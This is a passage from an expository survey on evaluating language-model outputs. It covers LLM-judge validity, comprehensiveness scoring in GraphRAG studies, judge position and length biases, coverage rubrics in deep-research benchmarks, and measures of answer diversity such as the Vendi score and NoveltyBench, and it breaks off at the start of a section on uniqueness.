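The usual defense of an LLM judge is that it agrees with people, so its scores are valid. This argument needs the further premise that the people's ratings are themselves a valid measure of quality. Suppose the judge's ratings have a correlation of r with people's ratings, and people's ratings have a correlation of s with true quality. The judge's correlation with true quality must then lie between

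rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If r is 0.8 and s is 0.7, both fairly high, the judge's correlation with true quality could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.99. The judge could be nearly useless if it shares people's errors and misses what they get right, or better than the people if it avoids their errors and shares what they get right.

The extra premise failed in one forecasting tournament, where human ratings of forecasters' explanations barely tracked the accuracy of single forecasts (see "Qualitative analysis of a forecast's reasoning"). A judge that copied those ratings perfectly would have tracked accuracy no better. An evaluator who chose judges by their agreement with the ratings could have rejected the scores based on GPT-4o's analysis, which were the more useful measure.

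An evaluator can also test a judge on answers whose quality is known in advance. For each exam case in *GPBam*, the judges grade three control answers along with the models' essays. The controls are the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. A judge should give the first a high score and the other two low ones. Krishna and colleagues used similar tests to expose the faults of ROUGE-L. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because rejecting a solution to the wrong case is much easier than telling a good essay from a mediocre one. *GPBam*'s judges also see the reference solution while they grade, so they can recognize it among the controls.

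For matters of taste, agreement may be the only thing to measure. If the question is which of two opening lines for a novel readers will enjoy more, their preferences determine the answer. In the formula above, s is then 1, the range becomes a single value, and the judge's correlation with quality equals its correlation with people's ratings.

This reply is right about questions purely of taste, but most of the open questions people ask models also depend on facts. Readers may like a proposal for speeding up drug approval that relies on a repealed law, and a judge that predicts their preference will make the same mistake. Even for the opening lines, the evaluator must decide whose taste counts, because a judge that agrees with literary critics may predict poorly what teenagers enjoy.

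Readers also differ in their preferences. If 60% prefer the first of two lines and 40% the second, a judge that names one line can match at most 60% of them. The evaluator could instead ask the judge for the probability that a randomly chosen reader will prefer the first line, and compare it with many readers' choices using the Brier score. The best answer would be 60%, which also records the minority's preference.

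## Relevance and comprehensiveness

Even when people disagree about which answer they prefer, they may agree that one wanders off the subject or leaves out something important. Wang and colleagues include relevance and comprehensiveness among the qualities to assess in answers to creative questions. Exact definitions of both are possible:

- Relevance is the share of an answer's claims that bear on the question.
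- Comprehensiveness is the share of the points a question calls for that the answer covers.

Relevance resembles precision and comprehensiveness resembles recall, the two components of F1. Computing F1 only requires counting words, but measuring relevance and comprehensiveness requires someone to decide what is relevant to the question and what a complete answer should include.

A related quality is concision, which an answer has if it can't be shortened without removing relevant content. *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) gives an example of an answer that is relevant but not concise. It responds to a question about a story: "What is Dr. Heywood Floyd's mission on the Clavius Base?" The answer begins "According to the summary provided" and explains that he is there to investigate an artifact from four million years ago. It then adds that he will ride there in a Moonbus, and that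 the artifact is a monolith identical to one earlier in the story. A group of language models marked the opening phrase and the added details as unnecessary, and rated the answer's concision at 3 out of 5.

A judge scoring comprehensiveness might have rewarded the same details. Kartáč and colleagues note that language models tend to confuse such criteria, so they instruct each model to consider only one at a time.

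The criteria conflict whenever a writer is unsure whether to include something. Suppose that 8 of an answer's 10 claims are relevant, and that the writer could add a claim with a 50% chance of being relevant. The expected relevance would fall from 80% to 8.5/11, or about 77%. In general, if r of n claims are relevant and the new claim has a probability p of being relevant, the expected relevance changes from

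r/n to (r + p)/(n + 1)

This is an improvement only if p is greater than r/n. Comprehensiveness cannot fall, because the answer still covers every point it covered before. Scoring only comprehensiveness therefore encourages models to include as much as they can, while scoring only relevance or concision encourages a single safe sentence, such as "Start preparing the application early."

### Coverage of what?

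Measuring comprehensiveness requires a list of the points that a question calls for. Suppose a company asks how to shorten its licence application for a new biosimilar, and an expert lists ten points that a good answer should cover, such as which stage took earlier applicants the longest. Two models answer:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 40 | 20 |
| Needed points covered | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
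| Comprehensiveness | 60% | 80% |
| Claims per needed point covered | 6.7 | 2.5 |

Counting claims favors answer A by two to one, although answer B covers more of what the company needs. Scoring relevance might not reveal the problem either, because answer A could include 20 claims about the history of one stage, and they would all still count as relevant because they are about licence applications.

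But answer B's advantage depends on which points are on the list. Suppose three of the listed points are in answer B but not in answer A. If a second expert replaced them with three points that only answer A covers, answer A would score 9 out of 10 and answer B only 5. Both lists could be reasonable, since one expert may be thinking of a company that has never applied before and the other of one that has applied ten times.

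An evaluator can take the list from experts, a reference work, or other answers. The evaluator can also use no list and let a judge decide what an answer should cover.

### The GraphRAG evaluation

A widely used test of comprehensiveness takes this last approach. The Microsoft paper *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh et al., 2024) introduced it for questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what the collection's main themes are. Plain RAG retrieves only the passages that best match a question, so it can easily miss a theme that runs through hundreds of documents.

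GraphRAG prepares the whole collection in advance. A language model extracts entities, such as people and companies, and the links between them from every document. An algorithm groups closely linked entities, and the model writes a summary of each group. To answer a question, the model drafts partial answers from batches of these summaries, rates how helpful each one is, and combines the most helpful.

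Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on transcripts of a technology podcast and on a collection of news articles, each over a million tokens long. A language model also wrote the questions, using a short description of each collection. It invented five users, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, or 125 questions per collection. One imagined user was a technology journalist who asked how the podcast's guests saw the effect of privacy laws on technology.

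No reference answers existed, so an LLM judge compared two systems' answers at a time on four criteria:

- Comprehensiveness: how much detail the answer gives to cover every aspect of the question
- Diversity: how varied its perspectives and insights are
- Empowerment: how well it helps the reader understand the topic and reach an informed judgement
- Directness: how specifically and clearly it addresses the question

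The full instructions for comprehensiveness also require the judge to penalize redundant or irrelevant material. They therefore combine comprehensiveness with relevance and concision, and leave the judge to decide how much each matters.

The judge compared each pair of answers five times and could declare a tie. These are the percentage win rates against plain RAG, counting a tie as half a win. GraphRAG has a range because Edge and colleagues tested four versions that differed in how detailed their summaries were. The other system summarized the source documents directly, without building a network of entities.

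| Criterion | GraphRAG, podcasts | Direct summaries, podcasts | GraphRAG, news | Direct summaries, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 72–79 | 83 | 72–79 | 80 |
| Diversity | 75–81 | 82 | 62–71 | 67 |
| Empowerment | 43–51 | 58 | 43–51 | 53 |
| Directness | 35–40 | 44 | 41–46 | 46 |

Both systems that processed the whole collection clearly beat plain RAG on comprehensiveness, with win rates of 72% to 83%, the highest being for the system without a network. In direct comparisons, the more detailed versions of GraphRAG were somewhat more comprehensive than that system, with win rates of up to 57% on the podcasts and 64% on the news. Most of the advantage over plain RAG therefore seems to come from processing every document rather than from the network, although the network reduced the computation this required.

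The results for empowerment are much weaker. The judge rated GraphRAG's answers as more comprehensive than plain RAG's, but no better at helping a reader understand the topic. Edge and colleagues had a language model analyze the judge's explanations, and the analysis showed that specific examples, quotations and citations mattered most for empowerment. They suggest that GraphRAG may lose some of these details when it summarizes the documents.

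Directness served as a control. A direct answer leaves things out, so a system that gives longer and more varied answers should not also win on directness. If GraphRAG had won on all four criteria, the judge might have favored its answers regardless of the criterion. Plain RAG won on directness in every comparison, which is good evidence that the judge responded to the criterion it was given. But a judge that treated "comprehensive" as "long" and "direct" as "short" would have produced the same pattern.

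One of the news questions asked which public figures appear repeatedly in the entertainment articles. Plain RAG listed Taylor Swift, Travis Kelce, Britney Spears and Justin Timberlake. GraphRAG gave a longer list, divided into groups such as actors, musicians and athletes, and the judge rated it more comprehensive because it covered more people from more parts of the industry. However, the judge received only the question and the two answers, without the articles, so it could not check whether GraphRAG's additional people appeared repeatedly or whether both answers had missed someone who did.

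### Checking the judge by counting claims

In a 2025 revision of the paper, Edge and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the number of factual claims in each answer. A program split the answers into claims and removed duplicates. GraphRAG's answers contained about 32 to 34 claims on average, and plain RAG's 25 to 27. The majority verdict from the judge's five attempts at each comparison favored one answer in 33% of comparisons, and in 78% of those the favored answer contained more claims.

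The remaining comparisons were ties or had no majority. Many were probably between two versions of GraphRAG, or between GraphRAG and the direct summaries, and these systems did not differ significantly in their number of claims either. The claim counts therefore support the judge's main finding that plain RAG's answers contained less.

But the count has the same fault as the comparison of answers A and B. The program removes exact duplicates, but new, irrelevant claims still raise an answer's score. False claims also count as much as true ones. On the news articles, one version of GraphRAG averaged 34 claims per answer, compared with 25 for plain RAG. If 30% of GraphRAG's claims had been false and all of plain RAG's had been true, plain RAG would have made more true claims, but GraphRAG would still have scored higher. Edge and colleagues did not compare how often the systems fabricated information,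 and they acknowledge that doing so would strengthen the analysis.

Agreement between the judge and the count does not solve this problem. Longer answers usually contain more claims, so a judge that simply preferred longer answers would often agree with the count too.

### Position, length and trial bias

In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (June 2025), Zeng, Luo and colleagues re-examined this kind of test, identified three biases that can affect the judge's verdicts, and proposed a correction for each.

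Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Zeng and colleagues had LightRAG, another system that uses a network of entities, answer the same questions twice, so the two sets should have been about equally good. The judge favored whichever set came first, and the two sets' win rates could differ by over 30 percentage points. To correct for this, the evaluator has the judge score each pair in both orders and averages the scores.

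Length bias is a preference for longer answers. In another comparison of LightRAG with itself, with position bias already corrected, the answers averaged about 200 tokens, and a difference of 25 tokens led to a gap of over 50 points between the win rates. Adding meaningless tokens could also improve an answer's chances. To correct for this bias, Zeng and colleagues have the system that gave the shorter answer write a new one, aiming for the length of the longer answer. If the lengths still differ by more than ten words after several attempts, a language model adds words that don't change the meaning. This worked for 85% of the pairs, and they discarded the rest.

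They use "trial bias" to mean variation from one run to the next. They compared plain RAG with FastGraphRAG five times on the same questions. Each system won twice, and one run was a tie. This is a reliability problem rather than a bias in the usual sense, because the errors don't consistently favor either system. To correct for it, they repeat the whole comparison, 25 times by default, and report the median and the spread.

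The combined biases can be very large. When one set of LightRAG's answers was longer and also came first, GPT-4o-mini preferred it to the other set by 90% to 10%. Four other judge models also wrongly found a winner, though both sets came from LightRAG. With the corrections, the two sets came out about equal. Passing this test is necessary, but a judge that picked winners at random would also pass.

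The corrections also changed the results for different systems. Under the old procedure, LightRAG beat plain RAG by 72% to 28%. With the corrections, plain RAG was slightly ahead. LightRAG usually gave longer answers, and the old procedure always put them first.

LightRAG's lead vanished, but Microsoft's GraphRAG did better. Across three collections of textbooks, GraphRAG ranked slightly above plain RAG overall. In every comparison that didn't involve LightRAG, the two systems' shares of wins differed by less than eight percentage points. Zeng and colleagues report results for separate criteria only on a collection about music, where all three systems with networks still led plain RAG in comprehensiveness. Ties often made up more than half of the verdicts on these separate criteria.

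The smaller gains may also be partly due to different questions. Zeng and colleagues object that questions written from brief summaries can have little to do with the documents. For a Harry Potter novel, one such question asked which quantitative methods can predict box office success. Zeng and colleagues wrote their questions from particular parts of each collection. In a test with 40 readers of the novel, the new questions scored 4.40 out of 5 for whether they could be answered from the text, compared with 2.92 for the older kind. But two thirds of the new questions in the main experiment concern a single entity or link. Plain RAG did relatively well on these and much worse on the broader third, which is closer to what GraphRAG was designed for.

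Equalizing length can also remove a real advantage. Suppose one answer is longer because it covers two more of the points a company needs. Asking the other system for a longer answer gives it a second chance to include them. This is fair if the evaluator wants to know which system does better at a given length, but it changes what is being measured if the evaluator wants to compare the answers users would receive.

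### Results after averaging both orders

Position bias is the simplest of the three to correct, and one comparison of plain RAG and GraphRAG shows what remains afterwards. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, had the systems summarize meetings and stories in response to questions. A later version of the paper, from 2026, gives results for two judges that saw every pair in both orders. GraphRAG's win rates against plain RAG, when it used its broad summaries, were (in percent):

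| Documents | Judge | Comprehensiveness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | GPT-4o | 29 | 91 |
| Meetings | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 57 |
| Stories | GPT-4o | 16 | 79 |
| Stories | GPT-5.4 | 8 | 54 |

GraphRAG's advantage in diversity remains after averaging, so position bias cannot explain it. But the advantage is large only when GPT-4o is the judge; GPT-5.4, the stronger model, came close to an even split. Length may still have influenced the results, because Han and colleagues did not equalize the lengths of the summaries for these comparisons. "Diversity" here means how broad a view the summary gives. The section "Diversity within and between answers" covers other measures.

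Plain RAG easily won on comprehensiveness in Han and colleagues' comparison, the opposite of what Edge and colleagues found. The type of question probably explains the difference. Most of Han and colleagues' questions concern particular people or events, so a comprehensive answer needs details that plain RAG retrieves and broad summaries leave out. For a question about the main themes of a thousand articles, a comprehensive answer needs material from across the collection, so both results can be right.

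Averaging can also hide a judge's failure. In another comparison, GraphRAG used more detailed material about the entities in each question. GPT-4o preferred it to plain RAG on comprehensiveness 97% of the time when GraphRAG's summary came first, but only 12% of the time when it came second. The judge mostly chose whichever summary it saw first, but the average of 54% makes the two systems look similar. Averaging removes the advantage of coming first, but it cannot make up for the judge's failure to compare the summaries carefully. An evaluator should therefore report the results for each order as well as the average.

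Researchers still use the original test, with some improvements. In *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026) tested a new way to group GraphRAG's entities. They generated 125 questions as Edge and colleagues had, randomized the order of the answers, allowed ties, and had five judge models assess each pair of answers three times. In a small check on 25 questions per collection, the majority verdict agreed with human judgements in 96% of cases.

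Hossain and Sarıyüce also checked for false claims by testing whether the records an answer cites support what it says. About 89% of claims passed for both the old and the new grouping, and they attribute the rest to evidence in records that the answers did not list individually. This makes it unlikely that one version won by inventing more claims. However, a language model also wrote the cited records, so a mistake in a summary could count as support for the same mistake in an answer.

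No step in their procedure equalizes length. Agreement with people is only limited reassurance about this, because people may also favor longer texts, as they did when they rated forecasters' explanations (see "Qualitative analysis of a forecast's reasoning").

### Coverage of long research reports

Listing the points an answer needs to cover avoids some of these problems, because the evaluator no longer has to judge which of two answers seems more complete. Several recent benchmarks use such lists to test deep research systems, which search for sources and write long reports on open questions.

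ResearchQA draws its lists of criteria from survey articles that experts wrote about their own fields, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The benchmark has 21,400 questions from 75 fields, and a report's score is the share of the criteria it meets. Padding doesn't directly raise this score, because an additional claim counts only if it meets a criterion. In the earlier example, answer A would get 60% and answer B 80%, whatever their length.

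*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes two other benchmarks with expert lists of criteria. Experts wrote the criteria for ResearchRubrics themselves and included qualities such as clear communication. The criteria for DeepResearch Bench II come from investigative articles by experts, and experts spent more than 400 hours checking them.

The lists differ greatly in length:

| Benchmark | Main source of the criteria | Average criteria per question |
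|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | Experts' survey articles | 7.5 |
| ResearchRubrics | Experts | 26 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Experts' investigative articles | 71 |
| DRBench Pro | Links between Wikipedia articles | 306 |

If all criteria have equal weight, missing one lowers coverage by about 13 percentage points when there are 7.5 criteria and by about a third of a point when there are 306. A short list may leave out something important, while a long one is likely to include details that few readers would miss. Therefore, 60% coverage means something different on each benchmark.

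*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds a very long list of criteria automatically. It starts from a Wikipedia article and follows links to other articles, up to three steps away. A language model selects ten groups of linked articles that fit a common theme and writes a research question about that theme. Every link becomes a criterion. For example, if an article about vaccines linked to one about refrigeration, the criterion would be whether the report covers how the two are related. The system that writes the report receives only the question.

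The links also make it possible to measure two kinds of coverage. Suppose two reports each meet 30 of 300 criteria, but one meets three in each of the ten groups, while the other meets 30 in a single group. A simple count would treat them as equal. Huang and colleagues instead calculate breadth, which gives each group equal weight, and depth, which gives more credit for following a chain of linked topics. They combine these as

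overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

A report with 80% breadth and 20% depth gets 40%, less than the ordinary average of 50%, so it can't fully make up for a shallow treatment by mentioning many topics. The following are three of the 16 systems' results, averaged over 144 questions (in percent):

| System | Breadth | Depth | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.1 | 61.9 | 57.0 |
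| Qwen3.8 Max, searching a copy of Wikipedia | 46.6 | 50.4 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.1 | 54.0 | 47.8 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall coverage of all 16. Qwen3.8 Max and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost equal overall, but Qwen3.8 Max covered more directions, while GPT-5.6 Sol went deeper into the ones it covered.

The list contains topics that a language model selected from Wikipedia's links, and the question deliberately doesn't name them. A report could lose marks for skipping a minor link and gain none for an important finding that Wikipedia lacks, so the top score of 57% does not mean that Claude's reports left out 43% of what readers needed.

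When Qwen3.8 Max used its own web search instead of the copy of Wikipedia, its overall coverage was 36.5%, more than 11 points lower. This suggests that the choice of Wikipedia matters, possibly because the criteria came from there. But the copy of Wikipedia was part of a separate research program with its own fixed procedure, which could also explain the difference.

The LLM judge's verdicts on DRBench Pro closely matched people's (average F1 of 0.893 out of 1). This shows that the judge can usually tell whether a report covers a given point, but not that a reader needs the point.

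A list can also draw on other models' answers. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a test of reports that help salespeople prepare for customer meetings. Its checklist began with 90 questions based on expert knowledge and data about the company. The researchers then added 83 more from a language model's analysis of reports by three existing research systems. Adding such questions can catch useful points that the experts forgot, but it also favors whatever these systems usually write about. If all three include a long company history, every good report must then include one too.

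The same test scores how well a report covers each point. A report that mentions only a customer's general priorities gets 2 out of 5, while one with names, figures and dates that a salesperson could use directly gets 5. A yes-or-no criterion could easily give both reports the same score.

A report can cover every needed point and still be unsound. Huang and colleagues note that checking facts can reveal unsupported statements but cannot penalize omissions. Checking a report against a list of needed points reveals omissions but may miss false statements elsewhere in the report. Some benchmarks therefore score coverage separately. *DEER* (2025) gives separate marks for coverage and quality, so a report with no omissions can still get a low mark for poor analysis. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which derives its checks from the kinds of analysis that recur in expert reports, excludes the validity of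 arguments from its completeness score because its rules for judging validity need further testing.

*RubricAtlas* also reports a useful way to test a completeness score by deleting material from a report. Removing one of the eight needed points from answer B should lower its score from 80% to 70%. An evaluator can also add ten true but irrelevant claims to the original answer, which should leave the score at 80% but would raise a count of claims from 20 to 30.

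Even a score that passes both tests doesn't count useful points that the expert left off the list. Other rubrics have the same limit (see "Ratings by people and by models").

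## Diversity within and between answers

Wang and colleagues also include diversity among the qualities of a good creative answer. The word can refer to three different quantities:

- Diversity within an answer is how different the points in a single answer are. GraphRAG's diversity ratings were of this kind (see "Relevance and comprehensiveness").
- Diversity among repeated answers is how much one model's answers vary when people ask it the same question many times.
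- Diversity across models or users is how much the answers of different models vary, or the texts that different people write with a model's help.

Suppose that companies ask five models, many times each, how to shorten a licence application. The models might behave in any of these ways:

| Behavior | Proposals per answer | Different answers from one model | Different answers from all five |
|---|---|---|---|
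| Every model always gives the same list of five proposals | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Each model always names one proposal, and no two models name the same one | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Each model picks one proposal at random from the same ten | 1 | 10 | 10 |

In the first case, a single answer looks diverse to its reader, but every company gets the same five ideas. In the second, a company gains by asking another model but not by asking the same one again. In the third, asking the same model again is as useful as asking another.

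Diversity also differs from novelty. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can give many distinct answers that are all unoriginal (see "Uniqueness, insight and inspiration").

### Counting different answers

The simplest measures count words. N-gram diversity is the number of distinct sequences of n words divided by the total number. For single words (n = 1), the answers "hire more reviewers" and "hire fewer reviewers" contain four distinct words out of six, for a score of 0.67. "Hire more reviewers" and "recruit additional examiners" score 1, even though they mean the same thing. Self-BLEU scores each answer against the others as if they were reference answers, so a high score means that the answers repeat one another.

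A second approach groups answers by meaning and counts the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model to apply it. The paper gives the model's accuracy on 100 further pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another, so the group counts are approximate.

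A plain count ignores how common each answer is. If a model proposes hiring staff 90 times out of 100 and sharing inspection results 10 times, the count is 2, the same as for an even split. The effective number of answers corrects for this:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that express idea i. Ecologists use the same formula for the number of species in a population. An even split between two ideas gives exp(0.693) = 2. A 90–10 split gives exp(0.325), or about 1.4, because the second idea is rare. Ten answers with ten unrelated ideas give 10.

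Another common measure is the average difference between two answers. If all the ideas are unrelated and equally common, this is the chance that two randomly chosen answers express different ideas. It is 0.5 for two ideas, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. Going from ten ideas to twenty hardly changes the average difference but doubles the effective number.

### Partly similar answers

"Hire more reviewers" and "train the reviewers better" are different but related ideas. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) extends the effective number to such cases. The evaluator first gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, and arranges the similarities of all n answers in an n × n table, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself. The evaluator then divides every entry by n and calculates the table's eigenvalues, which are n numbers that add up to 1. These replace the shares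 pᵢ in the formula above.

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2:

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 are thus as diverse as a 90–10 split between two unrelated ideas.

The score's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the similarities. Evaluators usually get these from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The collections differed in only one respect at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how far apart the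 topics were. A good measure should rank the collections correctly in all three tests.

No measure consistently produced the correct order. The best, Graph Entropy, had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the correct order, and the Vendi score had 0.77. The average difference between pairs, the most widely used measure, did worse than both, and Su and colleagues advise against it. Some results changed with the embedding model. The tests used single sentences, so the ranking of the measures may not hold for answers of several paragraphs.

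### Random text and the need for a judge

All these measures can give high scores to bad answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, note that random strings of text are as diverse as possible and completely useless. Irrelevant answers also score well, so a model that responds to the question about licence applications with a recipe, a poem and a weather report will score higher than one that gives three sensible proposals.

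Shypula and colleagues' remedy is to count only answers that are good enough:

effective semantic diversity = different acceptable answers / all answers

Suppose two models each give ten answers. The first gives ten different answers, of which two are acceptable, and scores 0.2. The second gives eight acceptable answers that express five different ideas, and scores 0.5.

This can reverse a ranking. Shypula and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions that had received further training based on people's preferences between answers. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 loosely specified tasks, and stories for 100 prompts. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors, and two programs were the same if they gave the same outputs. For the stories, GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity. The table shows how much more diverse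 the preference-trained models were than the base models, in standard deviations:

| Diversity score | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.58 |
| Taking quality into account | +1.29 | +1.53 |

Preference training made the working programs more similar to each other, but it produced so many more of them that their total variety rose.

The version of the program score used in these comparisons averages over pairs. As printed, its formula gives full credit to a pair in which one program works and the other fails. A model that wrote the same working program half the time and a broken one otherwise would score about 0.5, while one that always wrote the working program would score 0. This flaw may explain part of the reversal for programs, but it cannot explain the reversal for stories, where a pair earns credit only to the extent that both stories are good.

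A computer can check whether a program runs, but a quality threshold for proposals or stories needs a judge, which brings in the problems described in "Ratings by people and by models". If the judge gives unusual proposals low ratings, the threshold will remove the answers that a diversity score should reward. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) avoids a fixed threshold by building each item's quality into the Vendi score, but someone still has to supply the quality scores.

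### Repeated answers from one model

NoveltyBench tests whether a model can give several answers that are both different and good. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts, such as a request for a riddle, and took 1,000 more from real conversations with ChatGPT. They gave 20 models each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1 and counted the different answers.

A second score, utility, imagines a user who asks for another answer with a probability of 80% after each one. An answer earns points for quality, from 1 to 10, only if it differs from all the earlier ones, and later answers count less because the user is less likely to see them. The points for quality come from a model trained to predict human preferences. The maximum utility is 10, and giving the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24. These are some of the results:

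| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The tiny Llama model gave the most varied answers, but many were poor, so its utility was lower than GPT-4o's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored barely more than a model that repeats one perfect answer.

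Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written, and their answers were more varied than those of three leading models. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, the researchers named eight different cars, while five answers from GPT-4o all recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. However, one researcher named a 2025 model, and counting different answers gives that answer the same credit as the others.

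Zhang and colleagues compare eight people with one model asked eight times, and they acknowledge that one person would probably keep naming the same car. Whether a model should behave like one person or like a group depends on its use. A single adviser can reasonably give the same answer every time, but a model that advises millions of people influences far more choices than any single adviser does.

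### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether asking a different model gives more varied answers. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts from real users, 50 times each, and used embeddings to measure the answers' similarity. Within one model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

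In the best-known example, the models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the metaphors fell into two main groups, one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In 2,150 answers from the models Jiang and colleagues used, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many far less common ones, rather than two main groups.

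The effective number of comparisons in the 750 answers was 6.23. But 132 of the answers offered several metaphors, and most of the rare comparisons appeared only in those answers. Among the answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number fell to 1.86. The answers with several metaphors therefore made the collection look much more diverse than it would be for a user who wanted only one.

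Schaeffer and colleagues' more general objection concerns the similarity threshold. Jiang and colleagues mention, as a reference, that answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same prompt share a subject and often a format, even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how similar such answers are, using two methods to identify different ideas:

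| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to a language model | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to embeddings | 32% |
| Same prompt and same model, in Jiang and colleagues' results | 61% |

(The last figure comes from a test with a sampling method designed to increase variety.) A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. But similarities that high were two to three times as common in the original results as among pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real.

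Neither study shows that models are less diverse than people on these prompts. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Time was also among the least diverse of the 12 topics they tested, so answers on most topics are less repetitive than this famous example suggests.

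### Texts that people write with a model

Similar suggestions can also make people's own work more alike. In an early study by Doshi and Hauser (2024), cited in *Multi-Novelty* (Lagzian, Anumasa and Liu, 2025), readers rated stories written with help from an AI model as more creative individually, but the stories were more similar to one another.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose ten writers each invent their own ending, and readers give every story 5 out of 10. With a model's help, all ten writers use the same clever twist, and readers who each see only one story rate it 7. Every story's rating has risen, but the effective number of endings has fallen from ten to one. Readers who each rate a single story cannot detect this loss.

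### Methods that raise diversity

In NoveltyBench, when Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro were shown their earlier answers and asked for a different one, they gave about as many different answers as the eight people did. Rewording the question or telling the model to be original had little effect. But showing a model its earlier answers only helps a user who keeps asking, and two users who start separate conversations may still get the same first answer.

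Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with rewording the prompt, at least on some measures. They told models to act as a poet known for startling images that avoid clichés. Across all the models, a measure closely related to the Vendi score rose from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. The new prompt may therefore have changed the language more than the ideas. They did not test whether the metaphors were good.

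*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports a similar pattern in teaching tasks. Asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for diversity lowered Self-BLEU by 34% and embedding similarity by 28%. The models' texts were still more alike than those written by people, by 66% on Self-BLEU and 27% on embedding similarity. The models' feedback used a larger vocabulary but mostly the same kinds of comment.

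Developers can also change how they train models. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a form of preference training that rewards variety as well as quality, and reports improvements in both on creative tasks. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, further training of smaller open models had less consistent effects and often made the texts less acceptable. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues as concluding that the solution must come from training, and object that no evidence supports this. Another version of *Artificial Hivemind* calls training only one part of the solution.

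### When diversity is a merit

Diversity is useful to someone who is exploring options. A company that wants to shorten its application benefits from ten different proposals, even if eight are poor, provided it can investigate them and has the expertise to recognize the good ones. Without that expertise, it may be better off with two reliable proposals.

Diversity can also help represent several views, but the aim is then to match the views people hold, not to maximize the diversity score. If 60% of voters support a policy and 40% oppose it, answers in the same proportions have an effective number of 1.96. An even split scores 2, although it represents the voters less accurately.

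The error is more serious when the evidence strongly favors one answer. Suppose that 97% of experts consider a treatment safe. Answers that match this split have an effective number of 1.14, while answers that call the treatment dangerous half the time have an effective number of 2. Zhang and colleagues note that medical and legal uses call for consistent answers. For example, a patient with an infected wound does not benefit from a model that recommends seeing a doctor one day and taking leftover antibiotics the next.

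Even where variety is desirable, a diversity score does not show that any option is good. Ten unrelated proposals for speeding up drug approval have an effective number of 10 even if they all rely on a repealed law.

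## Uniqueness, insight and inspiration

Wang and colleagues' criteria for creative answers also include uniqueness and inspiration, and people often ask models for insights as well. The three are different:

- Uniqueness is a relation between an idea and everything people have already said. An idea is unique if nobody has had it before.
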